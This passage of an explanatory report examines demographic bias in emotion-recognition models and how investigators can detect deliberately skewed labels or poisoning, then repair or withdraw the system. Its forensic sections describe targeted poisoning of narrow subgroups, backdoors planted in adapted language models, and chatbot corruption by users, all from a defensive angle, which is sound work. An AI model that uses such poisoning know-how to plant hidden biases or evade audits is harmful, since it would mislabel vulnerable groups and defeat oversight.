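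Outsiders can mistake banter for hostility, so it matters a great deal who labels the tweets. "You're a fool" is often playful among African Americans, but a white reader may take it as an insult. For tweets rich in dialect, Dorn and colleagues accepted only labels from three African American annotators fluent in it. For the other tweets, they accepted labels from any of the study's 12 annotators.

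SpanEmo, a widely used emotion classifier, wrongly labelled 25% of non-angry tweets in General American English (GAE) as angry, and 60% of those in African American Vernacular English (AAVE). RoBERTa-go-emotions, another classifier, had a false positive rate for anger 2.3 times as high on AAVE tweets as on GAE tweets. The ratio for GPT-4o mini was 2.8, but its average false positive rate was only 12%, so its two rates were probably near 7% and 20%. SpanEmo had a smaller ratio than GPT-4o mini but wrongly labelled a far larger share of the tweets as angry.

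GPT-4o mini missed joy four times as often in the dialect tweets, although its average miss rate was only 9%. All the better models found too much anger and too little joy in these tweets, as the stereotype of the angry Black person would predict. The researchers traced part of this to swearing and to slurs that the community has reclaimed, which influenced the models and the outside annotators more than they did the African American annotators.

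The absolute figures for SpanEmo need some caution because Dorn and colleagues used a low threshold, counting an emotion as present if the model scored it 0.05 or higher. A higher threshold would have produced fewer false alarms in both groups and perhaps a different ratio.

Three African American annotators cannot represent a whole community, and about a quarter of the dialect tweets were labeled by only one of them. However, they agreed with one another about anger unusually well, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.71, against 0.50 among the outsiders. Using different annotators for the two halves could have distorted the comparison, but the African American annotators generally marked more emotion, including anger. That should have reduced false positives in the dialect tweets, so the mismatch probably made the gap look smaller.

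The tweets date from 2010 to 2014, and both slang and models have changed since. A present-day audit should collect new posts.

Dorn and colleagues also linked the full set of tweets to census data. Predicted anger was higher in neighbourhoods with a larger share of African American residents, with a correlation of 0.27 (0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one), and lower in those with a larger share of white residents, with a correlation of −0.51. These tweets have no human labels, so the analysis cannot separate false anger from real differences in what people wrote. A correlation of 0.27 also leaves about 93% of the variation in predicted anger between neighbourhoods unexplained. Combined with the error rates, though, these results show how a city that mapped public mood with such a model could mark Black neighbourhoods as angry.

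Herbert and colleagues also included GPT-4o mini in their 2025 gender test, with very different results. None of the six models showed a significant gender difference for anger. The p-values ranged from 0.38 to 0.97, far above the usual cut-off of 0.05. The total number of emotions each model listed for men and for women differed by at most 3%.

The results plausibly differ from those of the dialect audit because swapping the gender changes only a few words in a description somebody else wrote, whereas dialect affects everything a person writes. A vendor who offers a gender-swap test as proof of fairness has not shown how the product treats the way people speak, and GPT-4o mini could pass that test and fail the dialect audit. The gender test also compared a model's answers with each other, so it could not detect errors that were equally common for men and women.

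### Gender, age and accent in voices

A voice carries signs of gender, age and origin along with emotion, which makes it hard to tell what a model is responding to. Shamsaie and Modarressi (2026), in *When Entanglement Lower-Bounds Disparity*, dealt with this by using synthetic voices that all said the same words in the same styles. They had 24 voices speak each of 120 emotionally neutral sentences in ten styles, such as cheerful, sad, angry and bored. The voices covered two genders, three age bands and four accents.

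They played 11,520 clips from this collection to each of two commercial voice models from 2026. OpenAI's gpt-realtime-2 recognised the speaking style in 71.4% of clips with female voices and 65.2% of those with male voices. Google's gemini-3.1-flash-live recognised it in 73.0% and 67.9%. Both models did better on female voices, by 6.2 and 5.1 points, which is unlikely to be chance.

The differences between male and female voices may still be an effect of the speech software. Each clip is labelled with the style the researchers requested, and if the software produces livelier female voices than male ones, any listener would recognise the styles of the female voices more easily. People checked 8% of the clips and mostly agreed with the intended style (kappa 0.76), but settling the question would require separate agreement figures for male and female voices. Shamsaie and Modarressi list their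 reliance on a single speech generator as a limitation.

Their evidence from recordings of real people is more limited. A model built on WavLM, an open speech encoder, had a 4.4-point gap in average recall between men and women on CREMA-D, a set of acted emotional speech.

The same audit reports larger effects of accent, but it measured them with spoken questions about the content of a sentence, not with emotion recognition. On these questions, gpt-realtime-2's accuracy fell from 93.8% with General American voices to 88.1% with Mandarin-accented ones. Accuracy also differed by 3.2 percentage points between the age bands with the highest and lowest scores. A model that mishears words may well misjudge the speaker's emotion too, but the audit does not report how accent or age affects emotion recognition in these two products.

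*ERM-MinMaxGAP* compared results for men and women on 3,000 test clips of television dialogue in English, German and Japanese. In English, the accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-4o mini audio model differed by 5.9 points between men and women when it heard only the speech. This is weak evidence of a gap, because with 501 clips of women and 459 of men, chance alone can easily produce a difference of up to 6.3 points. The paper also reports only the size of each gap, so readers can't tell which gender the model served better. Averaging these sizes over seven emotions makes the gap look larger, because random differences in opposite directions add up instead of cancelling.

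A small gap between groups is not always a good sign, because a system that recognises emotions poorly for everyone will tend to have small gaps. In the benchmark, Ultravox, an open model, had the smallest average gap across the three languages, at 1.9 points for speech alone, but it was also the least accurate, with an average F1 of 27%.

A gap may also reverse when the recordings change. *Is It Still Fair?* (2025) tested whether speech models that are fair on one collection stay fair on another. In one condition, one method scored 74.2 for men's anger and 70.9 for women's. In another, it scored 57.7 for men's and 70.4 for women's. A voice product that favours women on studio recordings may therefore not favour them on telephone calls.

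*How to Explore Biases in Speech Emotion AI with Users?* (Borre, Wold and colleagues, 2025) asked 12 teenagers and 12 adults over 55 to express target emotions in Danish and English while a model scored their voices. The results did not differ significantly by age or language. However, with 12 people in each age group, a test has a good chance of finding only very large differences, of more than one standard deviation, so the study is too small to show whether the model is fair to older Danes. Some participants also made their own recordings and did not follow the task consistently.

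### The results side by side

The last column of the table rates confidence that a similar test of the same system would find a gap in the same direction, or again find none. The rating does not cover the size of the gap in ordinary use.

| System type | Audit | Groups | Measure | Gap | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial face services, 2018 | Rhue | Black and white men | Average negative scores | Anger twice as high for Black men (Face++); contempt three times as high (Microsoft) | Medium, for the 2018 versions only |
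| Open face models | Khan and Stinson | Black and White faces | Share of smiling faces among those with a negative label | 33% against 23% | Medium |
| Commercial face services, 2019–20 | Kim and colleagues | Young and older adults | Accuracy | Lowest for older adults in all four | High for posed photographs, for those versions |
| Open face models | Wang | Young and older adults | Accuracy | 12 to 15 points lower for older adults | High for posed photographs |
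| FaceReader | *Deep Learning-Based Facial Expression Recognition for the Elderly* | Four age groups | Agreement with people | None, except for children | Low: 80 generated images |
| Vision-language model from OpenAI | Tsangko and colleagues | Visible and hidden teeth, no demographic groups | Average recall | 11 points lower with hidden teeth | High for the shortcut; its effect on groups is untested |
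| SpanEmo, text | Dorn and colleagues | African American Vernacular and General American English | False positive rate for anger | 60% against 25% | High |
| GPT-4o mini, text | Dorn and colleagues | The same | False positive rate for anger | 2.8 times as high for the dialect | Medium |
| Six language models | Herbert and colleagues | Men and women in captions | How often the model chose anger | None found | Medium |
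| Two commercial voice models | Shamsaie and Modarressi | Female and male synthetic voices | Accuracy for speaking style | 5 to 6 points higher for female voices | High for these clips, low for real voices |
| Open and commercial speech models | *ERM-MinMaxGAP* | Men and women, three languages | Average of four gaps | 2 to 6 points, direction not given | Low |
| Speech model | Borre and colleagues | Teenagers and adults over 55; Danish and English | Scores for target emotions | None found | Low: 24 people |

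Many products on sale in December 2026 are missing from this list. There seems to be no independent public audit comparing results across groups for Hume AI's emotion models, Aeon's Mr Smile, or the call-analysis software that banks and call centres use. The tests of Amazon Rekognition and Face++ described here are at least six years old, and the vendors can change their models at any time. The face and text audits do not cover today's leading general models. The two commercial voice models are recent, but their audit does not establish how well they recognise emotion across accents and ages.

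## Looking for deliberate manipulation

Testing by group can show that a system labels calm people from one group "angry" more often than calm people from another, but not why. The comparison itself may also be invalid if selection has shaped the test data, unless the evaluator makes explicit assumptions about how the selection worked (Pfohl, Harris and colleagues, 2025, *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*).

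An investigator therefore needs evidence from outside the error rates. The investigator should first copy the data, labels, weights, prompts, thresholds and logs, because an engineer who corrects the labels in good faith can destroy evidence. It then makes sense to start with the records, which are quick to read and easy to lose, then examine the labels, and leave retraining until last because it takes the most work.

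### Origin and change history

The investigator uses contracts, delivery files and version histories to find out who supplied each component that could carry a group prior, when it arrived and who has changed it since. *AI Data Security* (2025), by the US National Security Agency and other American, Australian, British and New Zealand agencies, describes good records. The original dataset carries a digital signature, each person who revises it signs the revision, and every change goes into an append-only log, so that no one person can alter the data without leaving a trace.

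Few developers of emotion recognition systems are likely to have all this. A simpler record is a *hash*, a short code computed from a file, which changes if anyone alters the file. If the publisher of pretrained weights published their hash, the investigator can compare it with the hash of the developer's copy. A match means the copy is the file the publisher released, but not that the publisher's training data were clean. Hashes matter even more for collections such as LAION-5B, which are lists of links, because the image behind a link can change after the list is published. The NSA guidance tells curators to attach a hash to each item and users to discard any download that fails the check.

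Many honest companies keep poor records, so missing logs are not a sign of tampering. Logs that existed last year and have since disappeared are more worrying.

If the developer kept old versions of the model, the investigator can measure the group gap in each and find the release in which it appeared. The guidance's rule of thumb is that gradual change usually means the world has drifted away from the training data, while abrupt change more likely means somebody is interfering. A new supplier or base model can also cause an abrupt change, so the jump is mainly useful for identifying which release to examine.

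*Poison Forensics* (2021) introduces a method that starts from a known misclassification and traces it back to the training samples responsible. Provenance logs can then link those samples to their source. The method suits attacks that produce an obviously wrong answer. A group prior is harder to trace this way because each of its errors looks like an ordinary misreading of an ambiguous face.

### Comparing suppliers, labellers and dates

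An auditor who uses a table of labels by group to find skew can learn more by splitting it by supplier, labeller and week. If the developer assigned images to suppliers at random, the suppliers' rates of "angry" for each group should differ only by chance. If the suppliers found their own images, the rates can differ for innocent reasons, such as one supplier photographing football crowds and another weddings.

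Where several people labelled each item, the investigator can also check how often each labeller agrees with the others. *Brexit Means Brexit* (2026), a study of political opinion on Reddit, had eight people label each post and calculated how often each worker agreed with the majority of the other seven. It discarded the labels of workers who agreed less than 25% of the time and had other people relabel those posts. The researchers devised this check after finding that several prolific workers had not read the posts, even though the study had accepted only workers with an approval rate of at least 98%.

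For an emotion dataset, the score is more useful when calculated separately for each group pictured. Separate scores can distinguish a labeller who clicks at random, and so disagrees with colleagues about everybody's faces, from one who disagrees only about young Black men. The score cannot help with a dataset such as AffectNet, where one person labelled each image, and it penalises an honest labeller in a prejudiced team. *NUTMEG* (2025) describes a model that tries to avoid this penalty by separating careless labels from real disagreement between groups of labellers. However, *Are we chasing ghosts?* (2026) found that some of the polarisation in labels cannot be attributed to any grouping of the labellers, known or unknown.

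### Relabelling a sample blind

The auditor has already used blind relabelling to look for annotation bias. To compare suppliers, the investigator mixes random samples from the suspect supplier and the others, and hides the supplier and the date, as well as the original label, from the new panel.

The investigator can add a second list, of labels that look wrong. *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* (2026) finds such labels by training models on part of the data, predicting the labels of the rest, and noting where a confident prediction contradicts the recorded label. It then compares the number and direction of suspected errors across groups. In emotion data, this could reveal that one group's suspected errors are mostly "angry" labels. If most of the labels reflect the same prejudice, the models will learn it and will not flag the affected labels, so the human panel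 is still necessary.

Consider a developer who buys labels from ten suppliers. The new panel finds 400 neutral faces from one group among the images that supplier A labelled, and 400 from the same group among the images that the other suppliers labelled. Supplier A had called 48 of its 400 "angry", or 12%. The others had called 20 of theirs "angry", or 5%. The gap is 7 points, and its standard error is

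√[(0.12 × 0.88 / 400) + (0.05 × 0.95 / 400)] = 0.0196, or about 2 points

The gap is about 3.6 standard errors, so chance is unlikely to explain it. If the suppliers had the same rate, a gap at least that large would occur less than once in 2,500 comparisons.

This result is weaker if the investigator found supplier A by trying every comparison. Ten suppliers, six groups and seven labels make 420 comparisons, and the probability of finding at least one gap this large by luck among them would be about 15%. To check whether the gap is due to luck, the investigator can draw a fresh sample from supplier A and repeat the test on that group and label alone.

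The 400 labels may also not be independent judgements. If eight people each labelled 50 of the faces and differed somewhat in how readily they see anger, even a modest intraclass correlation of 0.05 would nearly double the standard error, to 3.6 points, and shrink the gap to 1.9 standard errors. The investigator should check who produced the 28 extra "angry" labels. If most came from one person, the problem may lie with that person rather than the company.

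Even if the gap remains after both checks, Supplier A may have hired careless people or people who share a prejudice, or told them to treat every lowered brow as anger.

### Training a reference model

To find out whether the skewed labels affected the finished system, the investigator trains a *reference model* in the same way but without the suspect source, and compares the gaps between groups in the two models. Baracaldo, Chen and colleagues developed this comparison as a general defence in *Mitigating Poisoning Attacks on Machine Learning Models*. They divide the training data by origin, for example by the device or account that supplied it, and train the model with and without each part. If the model performs better without a part, they treat that part as poisoned and remove it.

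When no trusted test data exist, they also take the suspect source out of the test set. In a small simulation, removing the corrupted source from only the training data lowered test accuracy from 82% to 78%, which made the source look useful. Accuracy fell because the test set still contained corrupted examples, on which the cleaner model's answers now counted as wrong. Removing the source from both sets raised accuracy from 82% to 93%. An investigator who tests on faces that supplier A labelled would make the same mistake.

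Baracaldo and colleagues measured accuracy because they assumed an attacker who wants to ruin the model for everyone. Someone injecting a group prior wants accuracy to stay high, so the investigator should keep the paper's procedure but compare the recall gap and the false positive gap instead, using a test set labelled by the blind panel.

The comparison also needs a control, because dropping a supplier removes more than the suspect labels. If supplier A provided most of the images of older women, the reference model will have seen few older women, and the experiments on AffectNet showed that this kind of change can strongly affect a gap. The investigator can avoid this problem by keeping supplier A's images and replacing their labels. If relabeling is too expensive, the investigator can train another model that keeps supplier A's data but leaves out a portion of the other suppliers' data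 of equal size and similar composition. If the gap closes only when supplier A's data are removed, those data are the likely cause.

One run of each model is not enough. Training involves random choices, such as the order of the examples, and a number called the seed fixes most of them. Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026), in *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, adapted the same speech recognition model (one that transcribes words, not emotions) six times with different seeds. On recordings like those in the training data, the six error rates were within 0.04 points of one another, so all six models would have passed ordinary validation. On a different collection of speech, the error rates were up to 8.57 points apart. In a third collection, the error rate for Black speakers, the worst-served group, varied by 4.68 points. Using about twice as much training data, with more variety,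 reduced the effect of the seed but did not eliminate it. *On The Impact of Machine Learning Randomness on Group Fairness* (2023) describes similarly large variation in earlier work on language models.

Ginjala and colleagues calculate that two systems, each trained once, must differ by 2.77 standard deviations before the difference exceeds what the random seed alone might cause. In the balanced FER+ experiments, the gap in recall for anger had a standard deviation of almost 5 points across runs, so the gaps of a single original model and a single reference model would have to differ by about 14 points to pass that threshold. An 80% chance of detecting a 7-point change in the gap would require roughly eight runs of each model. Sixteen runs are affordable for a small face model but usually not for a large general one.

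If a developer built the system by adapting a general language model, the original model can serve as the reference. Sun, Nita-Rotaru and Oprea (2026) tested this idea in *Localize-and-Detect* on models they had deliberately corrupted to insert particular content into their answers on one kind of task. Their method compares the adapted model with the original on 141 tasks, picks the three tasks where they differ most, and searches for content that recurs only in the adapted model's answers.

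- Of the 53 corrupted models that inserted the content in at least 60% of their answers, the method identified the right task in 45.
- It wrongly flagged 1 of 30 clean models. When the researchers dropped the comparison with the base model's answers and tested individual tasks, false alarms appeared on 28 of the 30.
- When they left the affected task off the list, the method judged 100 of 108 corrupted models clean.

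The method would need changes to find an injected prior. It looks for content that the base model does not produce, and "angry" is a normal answer from any emotion model. In the experiment, it missed two of the three strong attacks that inserted a word the base model also used. An investigator should instead send both models the same faces or voices and compare how often each one answers "angry" for each group. The last result also applies here, because a comparison that omits the affected group will find nothing.

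### Searching narrow subgroups

Someone who wants to manipulate a system without being noticed has a reason to target a small group. For example, a system might wrongly label as "angry" 30% of calm women over 60 from one minority, but only 6% of other calm people. If that subgroup makes up 1% of the people screened and half of those screened are women, the false positive rate is 6.2% overall, 6.5% among women and 6% among men. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between women and men, an investigator would need to test about 40,000 calm people of each gender. Testing the subgroup directly would take only about 40 of its calm members and 40 other calm people.

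Deliberate manipulation is hard to find because the targeted subgroup may not be among the few combinations of age, gender and race that an ordinary audit checks. Rose, Suya and Evans (2023), in *Understanding Variation in Subpopulation Susceptibility to Poisoning Attacks*, found that subgroups differ widely in how vulnerable they are, so a reassuring result for one is weak evidence about another. A workable compromise is to split the test data in two, search one half freely for subgroups with unusual error rates, and use the other half to check only the few that stand out.

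The subgroup may also match no census category, such as people who wear a certain kind of headscarf or callers from one town. Grouping test cases by how similarly the model represents them, without demographic labels, can reveal such subgroups.

### Evidence of intent

The steps so far can show that supplier A's labels are skewed and that the skew reached the model, but not whether anyone intended this. Most of the available evidence of intent also has an ordinary explanation.

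| Finding | What it suggests | Ordinary explanation to rule out |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier A's errors affect all groups and labels | Carelessness | Vague instructions to labellers |
| Most of its labellers see too much anger in one group, steadily over time | Shared prejudice | A rule in the instructions that fits that group's faces badly |
| The skew affects one group and one label and nothing else | Intent, or a specific stereotype | One labeller with a strong prejudice |
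| Someone changed many labels within a few hours or from one account | Intent | A bulk correction after a change of rules |
| The supplier or a customer would gain from the skew | A motive | Many people have motives and do nothing |

The third row calls for caution because prejudice can also produce a skew confined to one group and one label, even though such a skew seems deliberate. Psychological experiments on perceived anger in Black faces found this pattern in people who were not trying to harm anyone.

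Calculating the odds helps investigators avoid overestimating the chance of tampering. If only 1 in 100 gaps like supplier A's comes from deliberate tampering, the starting odds are about 0.01. Suppose a skew limited to one group and label is three times as likely under tampering as under carelessness or prejudice, and a burst of unexplained edits is ten times as likely. Together they raise the odds to about 0.3, a probability of about 23%. A clear motive, again three times as likely under tampering, raises the probability to about 48%. These numbers are guesses, and multiplying them assumes the pieces of evidence are independent, but the example shows how much evidence it takes to reach even odds when tampering is rare.

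Direct evidence of manipulation is much stronger than statistics. It includes written instructions that single out a group, a message asking for a certain result, a payment, or an edit made from the account of someone who was on holiday. The investigator should ask supplier A for its instructions to labellers and interview some of the labellers before sharing the statistics. If the investigator finds no direct evidence, the report should say that the labels are skewed and the cause is unknown. The developer has to deal with the skew whatever its cause.

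### What testing cannot find

Kulkarni, Chan and colleagues (2024), in *Hidden in Plain Sight*, found that a radiology model's overall performance can hold steady while one group of patients gets worse results. Breaking the results down by group reveals this, provided that somebody tests the right group. Luo and Shu (2026), in *Anchoring Bias*, found that unfair behaviour in models that handle both images and text can appear only under special conditions, so a model can pass tests on ordinary inputs even when the results are broken down by group.

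There are also theoretical limits. In its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, the US standards institute NIST (2025) calls poisoning aimed at selected cases "notoriously challenging to defend against" and cites an impossibility result by Jagielski and colleagues for attacks on subgroups. It also describes research showing that, without further assumptions about the attack, a planted hidden behaviour is indistinguishable from a pattern that occurs naturally in the data. In emotion recognition, a planted association between beards and anger can therefore look the same in the data as one that came from a web search.

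Tests that find no manipulation are therefore not enough to rule it out. The investigator also has to know who could have changed the system and whether a change would have left a record.

### Controlling who supplies and changes the system

NIST recommends protecting training data with access controls, cleaning and validating it, and recording its provenance in a form that others can verify. The evidence for these measures is uneven.

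A digital signature no longer matches a file if someone without the signer's key alters it. The NSA guidance applies this to datasets and says that if a database fails its certificate check at the start of a training run, the developer should abort the run and audit the whole database. *Preventing Machine Learning Poisoning Attacks Using Authentication and Provenance*, from Microsoft Research, extends the approach to the training software and the finished model, so that changes made to the weights after testing can also be detected. But a signature doesn't show whether the labels were fair, so Supplier A could sign all 48 of its false "angry" labels and they would still pass the check. There also seems to be no published trial comparing developers who sign their data with developers who do not.

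Formal certification has a similar gap. The guidance advises buyers to require dataset and model providers to certify that their products contain no known compromised data, but a supplier that never checked could truthfully certify this. The certification still gives the buyer a formal statement from the supplier, which helps if the matter later reaches a court.

Signatures are more useful when duties are separated. The person who hires the labellers should not approve their work, and the person who trains the model should not choose its test set or set the live thresholds. Any change to labels, weights or prompts should require a second person's signature. An append-only log also helps. Two people can still collude or share a prejudice, so the blind sample is still needed.

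Automatic cleaning, which looks for training examples that differ from the rest, has more experimental support. According to NIST, it works better when a large share of the data is corrupted and is less effective against stealthy attacks. But a skew small enough to escape a careful count will often be too small to change many labels, except in a narrow subgroup, where a few hundred examples may be most of what the model sees.

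NIST has documented attacks outside the laboratory on systems including Google's Gmail spam filter, the malware service VirusTotal and Microsoft's chatbot Tay, which users corrupted within a day in 2016. All three kept learning from what outsiders sent them after their release. An emotion recognition system that retrains itself on corrections from call-centre staff or security guards has the same weakness, so its operator should also hold those corrections back until somebody has checked them by group.

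### Removing suspect data

Deleting bad labels and retraining works well only if the investigator has found nearly all of them. In *Corrective Machine Unlearning*, Goel, Prabhu and colleagues (2024) corrupted a small part of the training data for image classifiers, then retrained the models without the corrupted examples that a developer had identified. Removing all the corrupted data gave the best result, but removing 80% of it was not enough to undo the damage, because the new model learned the same errors from the remaining examples.

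Some methods try to remove the influence of bad data from a trained model with less computation than full retraining. One that Goel and colleagues tested removed a planted hidden pattern when the developer had found only 10% of the corrupted examples, although the model lost accuracy overall. The same method failed completely when examples from two categories had been mislabelled as each other, the case closest to neutral faces labelled "angry". *Potion* (2024) reports that its method repaired 94% of the damage from planted patterns, compared with 41% for retraining without the identified examples. *MUBox* (2025) compared many such methods and found that their success varied significantly with the type and setting of the attack. None of these experiments involved emotion labels or a skew against a group.

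In the supplier example, deleting the 48 labels the panel overturned would barely help. If supplier A labelled 20,000 neutral faces from that group, about 2,400 of them have a false "angry" label, and the panel has found only 2% of those. The developer should set aside everything supplier A labelled, or have it all relabelled, and then compare the group gaps again over several training runs.

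## Correcting, restricting or stopping the system

Once an auditor has found a gap that chance cannot explain, or labels that somebody may have skewed on purpose, the operator can correct the system, restrict what it does or stop using it. Correction can take months, and meanwhile the system keeps flagging calm people from the affected group as, for example, "angry". The operator should therefore stop acting on the affected label at once. Switching the label off for everyone requires no data about anybody's group, so the operator doesn't have to sort people by appearance at the camera.

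The model needs the same repairs whether the prior was injected or accidental. If the evidence points to tampering, the operator also has to replace the suspect source and check everything else it supplied.

### Repairing the data

Skew within an emotion label affects models more than overall imbalance does, so the obvious repair is to give each group an equal share of every label. The simplest method is to delete images from the larger groups, but this can discard much of the data. Dominguez-Catena and colleagues balanced AffectNet this way and kept about 235,000 of its 282,853 images when they equalized men and women under all seven labels. When they equalized five apparent racial groups, they kept only 74,550, with 173 "disgust" faces per group. Their experimental training sets for race were about an eighth the size of those for gender, and the resulting models had error rates about 8%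 higher.

Balancing the groups without regard to emotion labels has a weaker record. In *Addressing Racial Bias in Facial Emotion Recognition*, Fan, Xiao and Washington (2023) kept most racial groups the same size and varied one group from no images to twice the others' share. On CAFE, a small set of posed photographs of children, the F1 score for the varied group rose by an average of 27.2 percentage points as the data approached balance. Some of that gain must come from showing the model a group it had never seen, since each of the other groups had only 40 to 50 images.

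On AffectNet, with 3,500 images for each of the other groups, F1 stayed around 55% whatever the racial mix, and the fairness measures stayed flat or fell slightly. Fan and colleagues suggest that biased annotators and errors in estimating race may explain this. Their sampling also preserved each group's mix of emotions, so any link between a race and an emotion remained in the data.

Relabelling addresses annotation bias, which balancing cannot do. In Chen and Joo's experiment, adjusted labels nearly closed the gap in how often the model called women and men happy. But relabelling properly takes a lot of work. Three new judgements on each of AffectNet's 24,765 angry faces would mean about 74,000 judgements, and the faces labelled neutral would also need checking because some may be angry.

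Reweighting takes fewer resources, and it keeps every example but gives those from the rarer group more weight in training. In *EMO-Debias*, Lin, Chou and colleagues (2025) compared reweighting with 12 other corrections for speech models. They built training sets in which, for each emotion, one gender supplied 20 times as many clips as the other, then tested the models on natural speech from podcasts and on acted speech. The table shows some of the results for one of their two speech encoders. The gaps are differences between men and women in percentage points, combined across emotions with more weight on larger differences.

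| Training method | F1, natural speech | Recall gap | False positive gap | F1, acted speech | Recall gap | False positive gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skewed data, no correction | 0.43 | 19 | 16 | 0.65 | 28 | 13 |
| Deleting clips until genders are equal | 0.35 | 9 | 6 | 0.60 | 9 | 7 |
| Reweighting | 0.37 | 8 | 6 | 0.65 | 17 | 8 |
| Extra weight on the worst-served group | 0.42 | 16 | 12 | 0.62 | 19 | 13 |
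| Adversarial training | 0.39 | 52 | 29 | 0.64 | 64 | 19 |
| Best method without gender labels | 0.43 | 18 | 13 | 0.64 | 21 | 9 |
| Data balanced from the start | 0.41 | 8 | 5 | 0.68 | 10 | 5 |

Reweighting more than halved the gaps on natural speech, but F1 fell from 0.43 to 0.37, a larger loss than the paper's word "comparable" suggests. Data balanced from the start gave gaps at least as small and a higher F1, so an operator who can record more people from the missing group should do that before relying on a correction.

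These tests used only clips on which more than half the raters agreed, so the corrections may work differently on the ambiguous voices in real phone calls.

### Discouraging the model from using group cues

*Adversarial training* is meant to remove information about the group from the model's internal features. A second network learns to predict the speaker's gender from those features, while the main model learns to recognise emotion and to make that prediction fail. In the table, this nearly tripled the recall gap on natural speech but narrowed the demographic parity gap between the two genders from 12 points to 3. A vendor who reported only demographic parity could therefore present it as a success.

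Lin and colleagues suggest that emotions often occur together in a clip, and that removing gender information disrupts what the model has learned about how they relate. They did not test this explanation, but it is consistent with the better results in *Is It Still Fair?*, where each model predicted whether a single emotion was present.

That study also tested whether a bias correction carries over to new recordings. It adapted models from English podcasts to podcasts in Taiwanese Mandarin and applied an existing reweighting method to the English data. For anger, reweighting lowered a measure of unequal error rates (0 is best) from 0.38 to 0.17 on English, but only from 0.46 to 0.42 on Mandarin. Adversarial training on both collections, combined with a step that aligned same-gender voices across the two languages, lowered the Mandarin figure to 0.29. This approach reduced overall recall by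 1 to 2.5 points and required gender labels for the Mandarin speakers.

Several methods work without group labels, which are often missing. *Mitigating Subgroup Disparities in Multi-Label Speech Emotion Recognition* (2025) infers groups from the recordings, either with a pretrained model or by clustering similar voices. *CO-VADA* (2025) alters voices in the training data so that each emotion appears in a wider range of voices. These methods are useful where privacy rules make group data hard to collect. But in the *EMO-Debias* comparison, the methods that ignored gender labels closed much less of the gender gap than reweighting did. An operator with no group labels also cannot check whether the repair worked.

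Developers of systems built on language models can try a simpler repair by asking for fairness in the prompt. When Herbert and colleagues added "Disregard any gender bias you have" to the instructions for Mistral, the differences between men and women hardly changed. When they added two example captions that differed only in gender and had identical emotion labels, the number of emotions with a significant gender difference rose from one to five out of 26.

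Fine-tuning worked better. The researchers took 100 captions, made a gender-swapped copy of each, and trained the model to give both versions the same labels. No significant difference remained, although there had been little bias to remove. The fine-tuned model also listed nearly twice as many emotions as before, and the researchers did not check its answers against the annotators' labels, so it is unknown whether accuracy fell.

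### Refitting the last layer

An image model can be divided into a large part that turns a face into features and a final layer that turns the features into a label. Hallmen, Kampa and André (2026), in *Whose Face Is It Anyway?*, investigated which part causes errors on children, using five open models trained on AffectNet, in which most faces are adult. All five tended to label an open mouth as surprise. But when the researchers kept the features and trained only a new final layer on children's faces, accuracy on children the models had not been trained on was 75% to 91%, compared with 48% to 66% for the original models.

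They then trained the final layer on adults and children together. On the two largest collections of children's photographs, accuracy was 13 to 28 points higher than with a layer trained only on adults. Accuracy on adults fell by at most 1.5 points. Labelled photographs of 10 to 25 children produced most of the gain. For one model, the share of open-mouthed faces wrongly called surprised fell from 38% to 7%.

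The gain did not carry over consistently to other datasets of children. When the researchers trained the layer on three datasets and tested it on a fourth, accuracy rose by 4 or 5 points for two models, barely changed for one and fell for the other two. An operator using this repair therefore has to collect examples from its own cameras and the people it screens, and repeat the work at each site where the cameras or people differ.

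Age bias can also be reduced with approximate age labels. Gaya-Morey and colleagues used software to estimate the ages of the people in AffectNet, then gave more weight to under-represented ages in training. They also tried training the model to predict age as well as emotion, and giving it age as an input. Recognition of older adults' expressions improved, especially for expressions with the largest errors. The test images of older adults were again the posed studio photographs from FACES, so the size of the benefit in a care home or clinic is uncertain.

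The operator should test the system before and after any repair, using new people and several training runs, because results can change with the random seed and, as *Bridging the Gap* found, with how researchers divide the data.

### Adjusting the finished system

An operator who cannot retrain the model can adjust its scores. If the model has learned that anger is more common in men, dividing each man's odds of anger by the factor it learned removes the difference. In the earlier worked example, where the factor was 2.8, this lowers the anger score of a man with a half-scowl from 59% to 34%, the same as for a woman with that expression.

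Real models learn only part of the prior, so dividing by the full factor can overcorrect. If the model had raised men's odds by a factor of only 1.7, it would give a man's half-scowl 46%, and dividing the odds by 2.8 would cut that to 24%. The system would then need stronger evidence from men than from women. The operator should estimate the factor from matched pairs of faces, not from the counts in the training data.

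The operator can also set a different threshold for each group. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) shows how to equalise error rates this way without retraining, sometimes by randomising decisions near the threshold. In the same worked example, the system flagged men who looked either clearly angry or ambiguous, but flagged women only if they looked clearly angry. Raising the men's threshold from 50% to 60% gives both groups a recall of 60% and a false positive rate of 0.6%. False alarms per 10,000 calm men fall from 360 to 60, while the share of angry men the system misses rises from 10% to 40%. The drop in false alarms is worth the extra missed cases in a security queue, but not on a crisis line.

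The main objection to group-specific thresholds is that two people with the same score get different treatment because of their group. US federal law forbids different cut-offs by race or sex on employment tests. The reply is that when a group prior distorts the scores, a common threshold looks neutral but already holds people to different standards. That reply is sound when the distortion has been measured. A more practical problem is that the system must know each person's group, and if it guesses from the face, it applies the wrong threshold whenever it guesses wrong.

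Refusing to answer avoids that problem. A system that gives a label only when the label's probability is at least 80% leaves out many of the ambiguous cases in which a group prior would determine the result. In the worked example, it would not label the half-scowl on either face. Some difference remains, because the label would reach 80% for a man with evidence of about 27 to 1, but would need about 78 to 1 for a woman.

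In *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (2021), Jones, Sagawa and colleagues found that letting models abstain on uncertain cases raised average accuracy but could widen the accuracy gaps between groups, because a model may be confidently wrong about people in one group. The operator should compare each group's error rate on the answered cases and the share of its members who get no answer.

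### Changing what the product reports

A vendor can change the system to report only visible facial movements, such as "raised lip corners" or "lowered brows", instead of emotions. These outputs are testable, and staff are less likely to see them as a diagnosis. A supervisor could still read lowered brows as hostility, so the contract should forbid the operator from converting the outputs back into emotions.

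Microsoft went further in June 2022, when it announced that its Face service would stop inferring emotional states. New customers lost access at once, and existing ones had about a year to stop using the feature. The announcement also covered guesses about gender, age and visible features such as smiles. Natasha Crampton, Microsoft's chief responsible AI officer, cited the lack of expert agreement on what "emotions" are, doubts about whether the inferences generalise across regions and demographic groups, and privacy concerns. Microsoft kept the capability for an app that describes the surroundings to blind people, where the output goes to a user who wants help and not to an official making decisions about the person on camera.

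### Human review, notice and appeal

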